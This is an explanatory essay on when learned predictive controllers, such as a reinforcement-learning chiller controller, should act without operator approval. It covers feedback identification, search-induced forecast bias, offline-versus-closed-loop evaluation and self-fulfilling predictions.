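# When a person should decide and when a learned predictive controller should act on its own

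## What it means to close the loop on a learned model

A learned predictive controller combines a model trained on data to forecast what a physical system will do under each available action and a rule that picks the action with the best forecast. Engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a cooling system, a distillation column or a power grid. Closing the loop means letting the controller's choices reach the equipment without a person approving each one. Until then, the software produces a number and an operator decides what to do with it.

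Removing the operator too early lets the controller run real machinery on a bad forecast. Keeping the operator means someone must attend to a decision every few minutes, and that attention is wasted if the person accepts whatever appears on the screen. Commercial cooling is a useful example because the decisions are frequent and one project has documented them closely. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane built a controller called BCOOLER for the chillers of two commercial facilities, drawing on earlier work in Google's data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its design and live trials.

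### One control cycle in a cooling plant

A chiller plant makes cold water, which pumps send through a building to collect heat from the indoor air. The warmed water returns to the chiller, a large refrigeration machine that moves the heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. The plant can meet the same cooling demand in many ways, such as running one chiller or three, running the towers harder so that the chillers work less, or supplying slightly warmer water. Most plants make these choices using fixed rules that engineers wrote from experience and basic physics.

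Many of the choices are setpoints, which are target values, such as a water temperature, that a lower-level controller then holds. Smith (1970) describes this inner loop in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*. A sensor measures the temperature, and the controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint and uses the difference to set how far a valve or other actuator moves. The inner loop has been closed for generations. The dispute over learned models concerns the outer loop, where a person or a model chooses the setpoint.

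BCOOLER starts a new control cycle every five minutes and has to finish its calculation within one minute. It reads 50 values, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines are running. It then generates up to 100,000 candidate combinations of 12 settings, such as the chilled-water setpoint, all within limits fixed beforehand. For each candidate, neural networks forecast the plant's average power draw over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements will reach. The program discards any candidate whose forecast breaks a constraint.

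Ten networks of identical design make every forecast, and the program uses the spread of their forecasts as a measure of uncertainty. In 95% of cycles, it picks the remaining candidate with the smallest value of μ + ασ, where μ is the average of the ten energy forecasts, σ is their standard deviation, and α is a weight that Luo and colleagues set to 1. It can therefore choose a candidate with a slightly worse average forecast if the ten forecasts are closer together. In the other 5%, it picks at random among candidates with promising but uncertain forecasts, to learn from the result.

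Suppose the winning candidate raises the chilled-water setpoint to 46°F, which eases the load on the compressor. The new setpoint goes to the building management system, the computer that ordinarily applies the fixed rules. That system runs its own safety checks and can change the setpoint before passing it on. The chiller's internal controller then adjusts the machine until the water leaves at the final setpoint. Five minutes later, the outer cycle starts again with new readings.

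Interlocks are protective devices that shut equipment down when a measurement crosses a hard limit. A chiller typically has one that trips when water stops flowing and another that trips when refrigerant pressure climbs too high. Engineers keep them independent of the optimising software because they should stop the compressor regardless of what setpoint any computer has written. Interlocks can protect a compressor, but a month of stuffy offices or wasted electricity won't trip them.

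### Forecasting what an action will cause

A model can forecast energy use accurately and still be useless for choosing a setpoint. On hot afternoons a building needs more cooling, so the fixed rules start a second chiller, and the records show two chillers running when energy use is high. A model can learn that pattern and forecast well as long as the plant keeps following those rules. A controller, however, must estimate how much energy the plant would use in the same hour, with the same weather and load, if it ran one chiller instead of two.

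Luo and colleagues examined that question in plant data by comparing hours with similar outdoor conditions. At a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), two chillers drew more power than one, but at 800 tons they drew less. Running a second chiller can therefore raise or lower power use depending on the load, which the overall association between chillers and energy doesn't show. Recorded data can reveal such effects if it includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and its result, and enough examples of each action under comparable conditions.

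What a model can learn from recorded data depends on the logging policy, the rule or person that chose the actions in those data. (Luo and colleagues call this the "behavior policy".) If a fixed rule always responds to the same conditions with the same action, the data don't show what a different action would have done. The usual check on a trained model is a holdout test, which scores its predictions on recorded data kept out of training. Those data usually come from the same logging policy, so the test measures the model's accuracy only for the actions that policy took.

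An A/B test measures the effect of a treatment directly by assigning units at random to one of two treatments and comparing the results, as when a website shows a new page to half its visitors. Random assignment makes the treatment independent of everything else that might explain the outcome. However, a building usually has only one chiller plant, so it lacks the many units that a website can assign.

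### Model predictive control and reinforcement learning

Controllers acted on forecasts long before the current interest in neural networks. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) defines model predictive control as a class of algorithms that use an explicit model of the process to predict how the plant will respond. At each interval, the algorithm computes a sequence of future adjustments, sends only the first to the plant, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

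In the version that engineers at Shell Oil developed in the early 1970s, the model is little more than a list of coefficients. Each coefficient is the amount an output has moved a given number of intervals after a one-unit change in an input. For example, a one-degree change might move a downstream temperature by 0.3 degrees after one interval, 0.7 after two and a full degree after three. The forecast for several such changes is the sum of their curves, each starting when its change was made. An engineer can print the coefficients and check whether they make physical sense.

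Reinforcement learning comes from a different tradition, in which a program uses recorded results and a numerical reward to improve how it chooses actions. For BCOOLER, the reward is the negative of the energy consumed. Many such programs learn to map measurements directly to actions, but BCOOLER learns to forecast the result of each action and then searches through candidate actions, so it operates much like model predictive control. One difference is that it scores only the next action instead of planning a sequence. Its forecast is based on the assumption that later actions will resemble those in its data.

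The models used for predictive control in the process industries are mostly empirical and developed through plant testing, according to slides from AIChE, the American professional society of chemical engineers. Luo and colleagues are therefore wrong about those industries when they justify their choice partly on the ground that model predictive control requires a detailed physics-based model of every building. Conventional and learned controllers can both draw on data, and the more important difference is how the data are produced. Before commissioning a conventional predictive controller, engineers systematically vary the plant's inputs, which they call excitation, and record the response. A learned controller often starts from ordinary operating records, made when nobody was varying the inputs on purpose.

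Both kinds of model are limited by their data. Qin and Badgwell warn that empirical models mainly fit between the points of a data set and cannot generally be expected to predict accurately beyond the range of the tests. A neural network's greater flexibility helps it fit a complicated plant inside that range but makes its behaviour outside the range harder to anticipate.

### Degrees of authority

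There are several arrangements between a model on an engineer's laptop and a plant that runs itself. The table shows the same change, from 44°F to 46°F, under each one, in order of increasing authority. The numerical limits in the fourth row are invented for illustration.

| Degree of authority | What the controller does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records 46°F in a log and sends nothing to the plant | Run the plant at 44°F, perhaps without seeing the number |
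| Advisory mode | Displays 46°F as a recommendation | Enter 46°F, enter some other value, or leave 44°F in place |
| Approval of each action | Prepares the command for 46°F and holds it | Accept or reject the command as it stands |
| Free action inside an envelope | Writes 46°F at once, because the limits allow 42–48°F and steps of up to 2 degrees | Watch, override if necessary, and rule on any request outside the limits |
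| Unattended operation | Writes 46°F while nobody is watching | Set the limits in advance, answer alarms, read the log afterwards |

The first row has a long-standing counterpart in conventional practice. Qin and Badgwell write that, as the last step before closing the loop, engineers load the finished controller onto its machine and test its predictions in open-loop mode.

Advisory mode and approval of each action both put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or carry out each action before it takes effect. In advisory mode, the operator chooses the setpoint and can pick a value between the current and recommended ones, such as 45°F, whereas an operator who receives a finished command only approves or rejects it. In either case, if the operator does nothing, the water stays at 44°F.

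An action envelope is the range of actions and rates of change that a controller may use without approval. Inside it, if the person does nothing, the setpoint instead moves to 46°F. The loop is now closed, and the person is a human on the loop, who watches the controller act and can override it. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for medical devices that stimulate nerves. It adds that automating the loop does not change clinicians' responsibility and only reduces how often they have to step in.

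BCOOLER belongs in the fourth row. The fixed rules ran each facility by default, and the controller's choices took effect only after an operator flipped a switch. After that, its setpoints were applied without individual approval, although staff could take back control at any time and certain failures automatically returned the plant to the rules. The rules served as a fallback controller, the simpler, proven controller that takes over when the learned one is switched off or fails a check. Unattended operation depends much more on such a fallback, because nobody is there to notice when something looks odd.

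A learned controller can also have authority over some settings in a plant and not others. Luo and colleagues let the learned model choose water temperatures and flows, but used hand-written rules to set the number of running chillers, because a chiller that has just stopped must stay off for a while and the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Their controller did not set the order in which the chillers take turns, which changes every few weeks.

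### From operating guides to closed loops

Industry tried most of these arrangements before 1960. *Process Computer Control Concepts* (Freilich, 1959) describes computers that calculated operating guides away from the plant, computers that supplied the guides in real time so that the loop closed "through the operator", and computers that moved the setpoints themselves. Early in 1956, engineers from DuPont and Burroughs had tested real-time guides by sending about ten measurements over a telephone line from a chemical process at Niagara Falls to a computer in Philadelphia. In March 1959, Texaco put a unit of its Port Arthur refinery in Texas under computer control. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) reports that the system took in 103 measurements and had 14 outputs, five of which drove valves directly while the rest adjusted setpoints. In the 1970s, engineers added models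 of how a plant changes over time, estimated from tests, and with them the methods that industry now calls advanced process control. Shell's first application dates from 1973. A later count by Qin and Badgwell, reproduced in Rawlings's *MPC*, found 4,542 applications across five vendors, 1,985 of them in refining.

Plants went beyond advisory systems partly for economic reasons. A practitioner interviewed in Control's *Smart manufacturing for excellence in process plants* says that plant optimisers which only advise "hardly ever provide sustained economic benefits". This is one engineer's opinion, but it fits the direction the industry took.

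Engineers have routinely used predictive models for closed-loop control for decades. They estimated most of those models from deliberate tests, so that experience is less reassuring about a neural network trained on whatever data the plant happened to record.

### What the decision turns on

How much authority a controller should have depends on four questions. Has the model learned what its actions cause, or only what tends to happen under the old control rules? Can anyone measure its benefit on a single plant whose weather and load never repeat, for instance by switching between the old and new controllers in random order? Are its errors contained, so that a wrong forecast wastes some electricity without damaging a compressor? Does the operator who reviews its setpoints reject bad ones, or approve good and bad alike?

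## Why a good holdout score does not show that a model can choose actions

A controller can improve on the old rules only by choosing different actions, and a holdout test does not check the model's forecasts for those actions. A model can forecast the results of logged actions very well and the results of other actions so poorly that the controller moves the plant in the wrong direction. This can happen even in a plant with one measurement and one action.

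### One log, many models

Let x be the temperature of some water in degrees above its target, and let u be the position of a heating valve relative to its normal setting. At each step the plant follows

x' = 0.9x + 0.5u + noise,

where x' is the temperature one step later. With the valve at its normal setting, the water keeps nine tenths of its excess temperature from one step to the next. Opening the valve by one unit adds half a degree. Suppose a fixed rule, u = −0.4x, ran the plant throughout the log. When the water was 2 degrees too warm, the rule closed the valve by 0.8 units, and the next reading was 1.8 − 0.4 = 1.4 degrees, give or take the noise.

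An engineer who doesn't know the two coefficients fits the model x' = ax + bu to this log. Because u always equals −0.4x, the model's forecast is (a − 0.4b)x, and the engineer can learn from the data only that a − 0.4b = 0.7. The true pair satisfies this equation, but so do infinitely many others. One is a = 0.7, b = 0, which would mean the valve has no effect. Another is a = 0.5, b = −0.5, which would mean that opening a heating valve cools the water.

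| Model | Forecast under the old rule, u = −0.4x | Forecast if u = x |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.5 (the real plant) | 0.7x | 1.4x |
| a = 0.7, b = 0 (the valve does nothing) | 0.7x | 0.7x |
| a = 0.5, b = −0.5 (the valve works backwards) | 0.7x | 0 |

All these models make the same forecast for every row of the log, including the rows kept out of training, so their holdout errors are identical, and a longer log would not help tell them apart.

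A controller that uses the backwards model to bring x to zero solves 0.5x − 0.5u = 0 and picks u = x. When the water is one degree too warm, it opens the heating valve by one unit. The real temperature rises to 1.4 degrees above target, then 1.96, then 2.74, and passes 5 degrees on the fifth step. At every step, the model predicts that the water will return to target. With the true coefficients, the controller would have picked u = −1.8x and reached the target in one step, apart from the noise.

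The backwards model's forecast differs from the truth by u + 0.4x, which is the difference between the chosen action and the one the old rule would have taken. The error is therefore zero throughout the log and grows as the controller's actions move further from the old rule's.

Real logs are rarely this regular, but slight irregularity barely changes the holdout score. Suppose small random adjustments to u had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the plant's noise had a standard deviation of 1. The mean squared error would be 1 for the true model, 1.0025 for the model with a useless valve, and 1.01 for the backwards model. Someone comparing holdout errors could easily miss these differences.

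### Identification under feedback

Control engineers worked out this problem half a century ago. They call a plant identifiable under given experimental conditions if unlimited data from those conditions would determine how it behaves. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, give the valve example in general form. If a proportional rule u = gy always sets the input u from the output y, any error in the input's coefficient can be cancelled by a matching error in the other coefficient, so the data can't reveal either error. Knowing g does not solve this, but it helps to know one of the two coefficients from another source or to switch between two values of g while collecting the data.

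When a plant runs under noise-free linear feedback, nobody can tell in general from its input and output records alone whether a fitted model matches it. Gustavsson and colleagues reach this conclusion by constructing a family of other systems that would produce the same records under the same feedback. A holdout test has the same limitation because it uses more records of the same kind.

Some data collected under feedback is still usable. The same paper reports that standard estimation methods give correct answers in some feedback cases, and that the best test inputs may include feedback. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, had already derived exact identifiability conditions for a plant with one input and one output under a fixed linear rule. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data*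 (2019), a study of power grids, relies on the general finding that the feedback must be of sufficiently high order, which roughly means that the rule must use enough past readings. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which knowing the controller gain makes the plant identifiable, provided that the setpoint or an outside disturbance also varies.

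These results assume a model with a small, fixed set of coefficients. A neural network can represent almost any function of the measurements and actions together, so the assumptions that would single out one linear model do not apply to it. If the old rule, however complicated, computed every action from measurements that the network also receives, then all networks that make the same predictions for the rule's actions fit the log equally well, even if they disagree about other actions.

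### A cooling model that ignored its actions

Luo and colleagues encountered the useless-valve model in practice while developing BCOOLER. They had less than a year of records from the fixed rules, which were fully deterministic and left many settings unchanged throughout. When they varied the action inputs of a trained network, its forecasts often did not change. The network was forecasting from the plant's measurements alone, and its error on the data was still low. Searching through 100,000 candidate actions with such a model is pointless because every candidate receives the same forecast.

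Luo and colleagues used sensitivity tests to find the fault. They worked with cooling engineers to list a few dozen relationships between an action and its result, and checked these against the historical data. In each test, they took one recorded moment, changed a single action and compared the change in the forecast with the change they expected. In one test, they moved the chiller setpoint half a degree either way from 42°F. As they added tests, they scaled the errors for each relationship and averaged them into a single score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

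The team repaired the model mostly by removing inputs. They started with the few actions that directly affected each forecast, then added a handful of informative measurements, avoiding those they knew to be misleading. They kept 50 of the 176 available measurements. They also gave different groups of forecasts different inputs, because a water-flow forecast needs little beyond the flow setpoint and some readings near the pump, while an energy forecast needs almost every action. The team accepted that mean squared error sometimes rose as the sensitivity scores improved. If they had selected models by squared error alone, they could have rejected the repair.

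The network still missed some relationships, including how the number of running condenser-water pumps affected total energy use, although those pumps draw a lot of power. The team hypothesized that the fixed rules had moved settings together so consistently that no model could separate the pumps' effect. They therefore discarded the old log and trained only on data from periods when BCOOLER had run the plant and tried varied actions, even though the old log was about ten times larger and the plant produced only about 300 new records a day.

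Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each repair contributed, because comparing versions would have required long side-by-side trials on the live plant. The sensitivity tests cover only relationships that the engineers thought to include. The team set the expected values partly from the old log, so a mistake in interpreting that log could carry over into the tests.

### Operators who know more than the sensors

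Fixed rules use only the plant's measurements, but human operators often know more. An operator may lower a setpoint because a conference will fill the building at two o'clock, or because a bearing sounds wrong. If that reason isn't recorded and also affects the result, it confounds the data, meaning that the action and the result are correlated because of something missing from the model's data.

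The valve example shows how far this can mislead a model. In this version, a random disturbance also warms the water by d degrees over the next step. No sensor records it, but the operator sees it coming and closes the valve by a further d units, so u = −0.4x − d. This cancels half of the extra warming, so the next temperature is 0.7x + 0.5d plus noise. In the log, the water is therefore warmer than usual after the operator closes the valve further than usual.

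Fitting x' = ax + bu to these data by least squares gives a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the same backwards model as before, but this time it beats the true coefficients in the holdout test. It predicts the next value exactly, as 0.7x + 0.5d, because the valve position reflects what the operator knew about d. The true coefficients predict 0.7x − 0.5d and miss by d at every step. More data would only make it more certain that the wrong model scores better.

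That model forecasts well as long as the operator keeps setting the valve. Once a controller sets it, the valve's position no longer helps predict the coming disturbance, and choosing actions with the model drives the temperature away from the target, as before.

Control theorists describe this as a correlation between the input and the noise. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) notes that feedback introduces such a correlation, which violates an assumption of methods designed for plants without feedback. In *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, Ljung and Forssell (1999) show how a suitable noise model can avoid the resulting bias. This works when past readings contain traces of the disturbance, but it cannot recover what an operator learned from a phone call before any sensor responded.

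### Choosing the best of many forecasts

Searching for the best action creates another error, even when the model is right on average. Suppose a controller compares K candidate actions that would all use the same amount of power, and its forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation s. The controller picks the action with the lowest forecast, which is the one whose power use the model underestimates most.

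We can bound the expected size of this underestimate, M. For any positive number t, the average of e^(tM) is at most the sum of the averages of e^(t × error) over the K errors, which is K·e^(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the average of M is at most (ln K)/t + ts²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2 ln K)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln K). For 100,000 candidates, the bound is 4.8s and the exact average is about 4.4s.

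Suppose every candidate action would draw 500 kW and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 10 kW. The lowest forecast, which the search selects, would be about 456 kW on average, but the plant would still draw 500 kW. A holdout test would not reveal this gap, because the old rule chose the logged actions without using the model's forecasts. The model's errors can therefore average out to zero across the log, even though the search favors actions whose power draw the model underestimates.

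The same bias affects constraints. BCOOLER discards candidates that it forecasts will break a limit, so a candidate that would break one can remain if BCOOLER wrongly forecasts that it will stay within the limit.

In practice, the bias is smaller than 4.8s when some candidates are truly much better than others, because their real advantages then have more influence on the choice. It is also smaller when candidates share errors. For example, a misread outdoor temperature may raise every forecast by the same amount without changing their order. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the limit becomes s√(2(1 − ρ) ln K), which is 1.5s for 100,000 candidates when ρ is 0.9.

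BCOOLER's prediction errors are probably strongly correlated across candidate actions. All the candidates start from the same plant readings, and Luo and colleagues generate most of them close to the previous action, where a smooth network tends to make similar errors. The few candidates farther away share less of that error, so they are more likely to be chosen by mistake. Adding the spread of the ten networks' forecasts to the score counteracts this only where the networks disagree. If all ten learned the same wrong relationship from the same log, the spread can be small and the penalty offers little protection.

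### Advice scored by the controller's own model

Some developers try to go beyond a holdout test by replaying a log and computing what their controller would have done. Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, did this for a cigarette factory's conditioning drum, which treats tobacco with steam and water to bring it to a set moisture and temperature. They call this "advisor mode", although no operator receives advice. At each step, their program reads the recorded state, computes a recommended action, and uses the controller's own model to predict the next state. It then moves to the next recorded state and repeats.

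Wu and colleagues scored the results with the process capability index (Cpk), the distance from the average to the nearer specification limit divided by three standard deviations. Tighter control around the target gives a higher Cpk. On 16 production batches left out of the initial training, they compared the Cpk of the predicted states with that of the recorded states. The predicted states had a higher Cpk for furnace temperature, outlet moisture and outlet temperature, which the paper's abstract presents as a significant improvement over historical operation.

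The comparison cannot show whether the model is wrong about an action's effect. If the backwards valve model went through the same procedure, its advice would be restricted to within about 10% of the logged action, as in most of Wu and colleagues' experiment. The old rule used −0.4x, so the controller would choose −0.36x, the permitted value closest to its unrestricted choice. It would predict a next temperature of 0.68x, which looks better than the logged 0.7x. The real plant would reach 0.72x, which is worse. The limit keeps the harm small, but the evaluation would still report it as a benefit.

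The predictions can also look better without any change in the actions, because they omit the noise that affects real measurements. In the valve plant, forecasts for the logged actions vary only 0.7 times as much as the recorded temperatures. With the average on target, this smaller spread alone raises the Cpk by 43%. The size of this effect in the tobacco study depends on how unpredictable each step was. A fairer baseline would have been the score of the model's forecasts for the actions the factory took.

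The test misses a third kind of error because it returns to the recorded state at every step, so the controller's advice never affects its later inputs. Tobacco also spends about five to eight minutes in the drum, so much of the effect of a change in water flow would appear after the single step being scored.

The choice of inputs may be another problem. Only five of the model's seven inputs are adjustable. The other two are measured disturbances, including the moisture of the incoming tobacco. Wu and colleagues describe limits and penalties for all seven, which suggests that the program could improve its predicted results by choosing a different moisture for tobacco that had already arrived.

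This kind of replay can still show whether a controller produces feasible recommendations in time and how often they differ from past practice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the replay doesn't produce a closed-loop trajectory. The reported gains are therefore the model's predictions of how well its own recommendations would work, and the study did not measure how the drum would have responded to them.

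### Prediction scores and driving scores

Researchers in automated driving can directly compare a model's offline score with its performance in use, because they can let the same model drive repeatedly in a simulator. An open-loop test evaluates the model's output on a recorded drive, and a closed-loop test lets the model control the car.

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to predict steering angles from camera images. They compared each model's squared error on recorded drives with the share of simulated trips it completed. Among the better-scoring half of the models, the correlation between the two had a strength of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Of two models with similar prediction errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed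 had made a large error during a turn, which an average over a long drive can hide.

The correlation improved when the recorded test drives included more situations away from the expert driver's usual path. It rose to 0.54 when the researchers added disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they used side cameras as well as the forward one.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found an even stronger mismatch between prediction and driving in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of real driving. A simple learned planner scored 86 out of 100 for predicting the human driver's path but 54 for driving. A hand-written car-following rule more than twenty years old scored 38 for prediction and 77 for driving. In one scenario, the learned planner's small errors accumulated until the car left the road.

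The benchmark's own description, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), warns that the simulated traffic follows a rule similar to the rule-based planner's, which may give that planner an unfair advantage. However, Dauner and colleagues also ran a version in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and the rule-based planner still led 76 to 50.

"Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning" shows that a planner can gain a much better prediction score without driving any better. The paper's improved rule-based planner scored 92 for driving and 42 for prediction. Adding learned corrections to the part of its planned path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator does not use to choose the car's immediate movements, doubled the prediction score to 84 but left the driving score at 92.

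Newer open-loop measures predict driving performance better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for driving systems. Distance from the human driver's path still failed to predict driving performance across seven systems. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, but the figures in its table give about −0.14, and neither is strong evidence with so few systems. A newer score checks whether a planned four-second path would cause a collision, leave the road or make enough progress. Its rank correlation with driving performance was 0.90 across eight systems.

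Even that score misranked some of the good systems. SafeDrive ranked third in the open-loop test but fifth in driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution and the resulting penalties for slow progress. The systems also used different sensors and training data, and repeated runs of the same model can differ by about five points, which further weakens the comparison. On another benchmark, *DriveE2E* (2025) found that the model with the best open-loop score was not the best driver, although one model came last in both tests. Open-loop scores can help eliminate poor models but are less dependable for choosing among the best.

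Two differences limit what these results imply for a cooling plant. The driving comparisons took place in simulators, and the older scores measured agreement with a human driver, whereas a plant model forecasts the result of an action. The newer driving score is closer to what a plant needs because it calculates the consequences of a proposed path. This calculation is possible because the geometry of a moving car is well understood and recorded traffic is a reasonable substitute for real traffic over a few seconds. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their chiller plants, so they could not calculate the effect of an untried setpoint in the same way.

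### When a holdout test is enough

A holdout test can be enough if the logged actions were randomised or well varied, the controller will encounter the same range of conditions as in the log, and the effects of each action end quickly.

The effects of actions are easier to separate in the data when the actions vary more. If the scatter in the valve example had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.1, the backwards model's mean squared error would be 2, compared with 1 for the true model, and the holdout test would expose the backwards model. Choosing actions at random also removes confounding by operators. Without randomisation, nobody can confirm from the log alone that it includes every important reason for the operators' actions.

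Randomised data can also test the controller's choices without relying on its forecasts. If the logging policy chose among ten setpoints with equal probability, about one record in ten would match the new controller's choice, and those records would show the results of that choice without the selection error. This method becomes impractical when a controller adjusts many settings together, because 12 settings with only three possible values each have 531,441 combinations. BCOOLER collected about 10,000 records a month, so its developers had to rely on a model to predict the results of combinations missing from the data.

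The held-out data must also cover the conditions in which the controller will work, including any that its own actions create. A test on mild spring days gives little evidence of how the model will perform in a heatwave. Holding out whole days or weeks gives a better test than holding out scattered five-minute records, because neighbouring records are often nearly identical.

Finally, the result recorded for each action must show that action's effects. A pump can reach a new flow setpoint within about five minutes, and the effect of the previous setpoint disappears quickly, so a 15-minute forecast can capture most of what matters. But a chiller must stay off for a while after it is stopped, so a model could forecast the next 15 minutes perfectly and still recommend a shutdown that leaves the building short of cooling an hour later.

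## How a model in use changes the data it is judged by

Once a model is in use, people or a controller act on its forecasts, and those actions change what the plant does next. Acting on a forecast can make it come true or make it wrong. The accuracy engineers measure after launch is therefore a poor guide to whether the model helped, even if the model was sound at launch.

### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

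Suppose a model flags 100 machines, giving each an 80% chance of failing this season. The maintenance crew services all of them, and 10 fail. A monitoring report would show 80 expected failures and 10 actual ones, so the model would appear to have overestimated the risk eightfold. Perhaps servicing prevented 70 failures, or perhaps the machines were never likely to fail. The records fit both explanations because the crew serviced every flagged machine.

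*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When it predicts a high risk, clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

The size of the apparent error depends on what people do with the forecast. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes this using q, the added probability that an alert leads to an intervention, and e, the probability that the intervention prevents the event. If a flagged machine would fail with probability r when nobody intervenes, and nobody would have serviced it without the alert, the observed failure rate is r(1 − qe). With r = 0.8, q = 1 and e = 0.875, the rate is 10%. If a busy crew gets to only half of the flagged machines, the rate rises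 to 45%, so the model looks more accurate when the crew services fewer machines.

Retraining on these records can undo the benefit. The new model forecasts a 10% failure rate for such machines, so next season the crew doesn't service them and 80 fail. The model after that forecasts 80% again, and the cycle repeats. Including servicing as an input would stop the swings, because the model could then forecast 80% without service and 10% with it. But if the crew services every such machine for several years, the 80% figure will be based entirely on old records.

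### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

A harmful model that looks accurate can be harder to notice than a useful one that looks wrong. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues work out when a model can harm patients and still appear to predict well. They consider one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one feature that divides patients into two groups. Clinicians treat either everyone or no one before they have the model, and afterwards treat only the group whose forecast is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

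The model is judged by its discrimination, meaning how well it ranks people who will have the outcome above those who won't. The measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

In their hypothetical example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer but wants to give less because of the side effects. It builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best forecasts, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all. The hospital has therefore withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.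 More of these patients die within six months, as the model forecast, so its AUC rises.

A plant can make the same mistake with its pumps. Suppose a crew overhauls 100 newer and 100 older pumps every year, and 95 of the newer ones and 80 of the older ones last the year. A model correctly forecasts that the older pumps are more likely to fail. The manager is short of staff and stops overhauling the older pumps, reasoning that they will fail anyway. The newer pumps do as well as before, but only 50 of the older ones now last the year. Failures rise from 25 to 55, while the model's AUC improves from 0.67 to 0.78.

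Because the new policy changes the treatment of only one group, the change in AUC shows which way that group's outcomes moved. The AUC rises if the two groups' outcomes move further apart in the direction the model forecast. The policy does harm if it withdraws a treatment that worked or adds one that makes outcomes worse. Taking an effective treatment away from the group with the worse forecast therefore does harm and raises the AUC. These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy on historical data, so a good validation score does not rule out harm. The table condenses van Amsterdam and colleagues' list of the possible cases.

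| Policy before and after the model | If the AUC rises, the change was | If the AUC falls, the change was |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone, then only low-risk cases | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Treat no one, then only low-risk cases | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat everyone, then only high-risk cases | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Treat no one, then only high-risk cases | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row covers a crew that serviced no machines before the model was introduced and now services those at highest risk. If servicing works, the AUC falls, and a manager who watches only the AUC might withdraw a useful model.

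In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not unusually strong. They recommend the table only for reviewing models already deployed without a proper evaluation. The table also assumes that the earlier policy was uniform, whereas most maintenance crews already choose which machines to service.

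### Why steady calibration can mean nothing changed

Calibration depends on the values of the forecasts, not only on their ranking, as discrimination does. A model is calibrated if outcomes occur as often as it predicts, so that 30% of the cases it gives a 30% chance have the outcome. In the same two-group setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it made no difference to outcomes.

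The proof is short. For either group, let p₀ be the chance of the outcome without treatment and p₁ the chance with it. Let π be 1 if the policy treats the group and 0 if it does not. The group's outcome rate is then p₀ + π(p₁ − p₀), and the new policy changes it by

(π_new − π_old)(p₁ − p₀).

If a model is calibrated both before and after it is put into use, its single forecast for a group equals the group's outcome rate in both periods, so the rate did not change. Either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect on the rate.

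The argument holds only if each group has its own forecast. If groups share a forecast, a gain in one can cancel a loss in another, and the model can stay calibrated while both change.

The theorem applies to models that forecast outcomes without specifying the action. A controller such as BCOOLER forecasts the result of each candidate action, so its forecasts can stay accurate while its choices save energy. The theorem does apply to failure alarms, and to a network that ignores its action inputs, as BCOOLER's early version often did. If that network's forecasts stayed calibrated after launch, the controller's new actions probably made little difference.

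### Stable models and good results

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced a mathematical framework for the subject, in which D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when the model with parameters θ is in use. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on D(θ) returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest prediction error when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

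"Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to show that retraining can settle on a model that doesn't have the lowest error. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so the forecast itself shifts the coin, and ε sets how strongly. Each retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, and repeated retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε). When the forecast's effect on the coin is included, the squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

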